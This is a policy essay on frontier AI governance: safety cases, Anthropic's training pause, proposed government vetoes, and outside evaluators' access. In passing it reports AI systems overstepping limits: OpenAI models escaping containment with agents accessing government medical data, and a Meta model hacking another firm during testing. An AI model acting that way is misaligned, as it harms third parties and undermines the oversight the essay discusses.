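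OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Such a requirement puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is the arrangement Thiokol's managers were used to before the Challenger launch.

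One drawback of earlier controls is that reviewers know less about a model before training than after it. A reviewer who must approve a training run can examine the computers, the monitoring and the results from the previous model, but cannot test the new one. She will therefore more often approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. The stages still work well together if each review covers the harm that could happen before the next one. The first review then needs to establish only that the company can train and test the model safely, and a later review can decide on release.

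Anthropic's announcement affected an earlier stage of development than the others did. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

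Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help to develop more advanced ones, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A waiting period applies to every model, harmful or harmless, so nobody has to risk their career by objecting. But it adds little safety if testers are too busy to use the 14 days or nobody can extend them after a bad result.

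Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, but in November it paused anyway. This supports the view that a company can act responsibly without a binding rule. But if a pause depends on the chief executive's judgement, the chief executive can also end it, just as Marshall's managers could waive their own launch constraints. Outsiders can't tell in advance what evidence would make Anthropic extend the delay, or what would make its rivals pause too.

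### Should the last veto lie outside the firm?

Amodei does not want release decisions to stay with companies. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a system modelled on aviation safety. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) sets out the main steps. Models above a set amount of computing power would undergo mandatory third-party testing for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model that failed. Amodei wanted to restrict this power to those four risks and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to saanyaojha's *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, the government could also revoke a deployment.

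In his November essay, he also moved the proposed veto earlier, calling for a block on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposed placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies.

Jackson reaches a similar conclusion from the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argues that companies profit from having the best model on the market and that a rival might take advantage of a delay. He also doubts that OpenAI deserves blind trust, because it has repeatedly failed to contain its models and was slow to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

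The economic case for an outside veto depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a harmless release gains the company 1, while a harmful one loses the company 4 and everyone else 15. Even if its managers calculate perfectly, the company will release whenever the risk of harm is below 20%, although the limit would be 5% if they counted everybody's losses. A candidate with a 12% risk is worth 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.40 to the company, but it imposes an average loss of 0.12 × 15 = 1.80 on others. An internal safety team might block it, but only as long as the company tolerates a veto that reduces its profits.

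Counting other people's gains can reverse the answer. If a harmless release also brings customers and others a gain of 3, the total gain is 4 and the threshold rises to 4/23, or about 0.17. The same candidate is then worth 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 19 = 1.24 overall, so a regulator should let it through. But a regulator who is blamed for harmful releases and gets no credit for useful ones would probably block it. This is the best argument against an outside veto, and restricting the veto to catastrophic risks, as Amodei proposes, only partly answers it.

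The proposed government veto would apply to every company in the country, so a careful company would not lose customers to a domestic rival with lower standards. The veto would not bind developers abroad, however. Amodei himself rejects a general halt to AI development because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he estimates that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

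The White House has opposed binding limits. Axios reported in September that President Trump thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Under it, other firms would set up committees similar to OpenAI's but keep the final decision themselves.

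Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delays at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies sometimes stop themselves, but not how often a company should have stopped and did not. Meta's model also hacked another firm during testing, before any decision on release.

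OpenAI has taken a position between these views. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in a post published hours after Amodei's November essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to cross a limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The post did not specify who would enforce the limits, and therefore who would hold the veto, or what role governments would have.

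Outsiders have gained more access to models but no right to block a release. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A chief executive who released a model despite an unfavourable report would have to defend the decision in public, so published findings, like a written record of overrides, make the assessors harder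 to ignore.

A government with a veto would need at least as much access. OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published because it calculated them with internal code. A regulator who relied on such figures would depend on the developer's own account, like a safety team that sees only the product team's recommendations.
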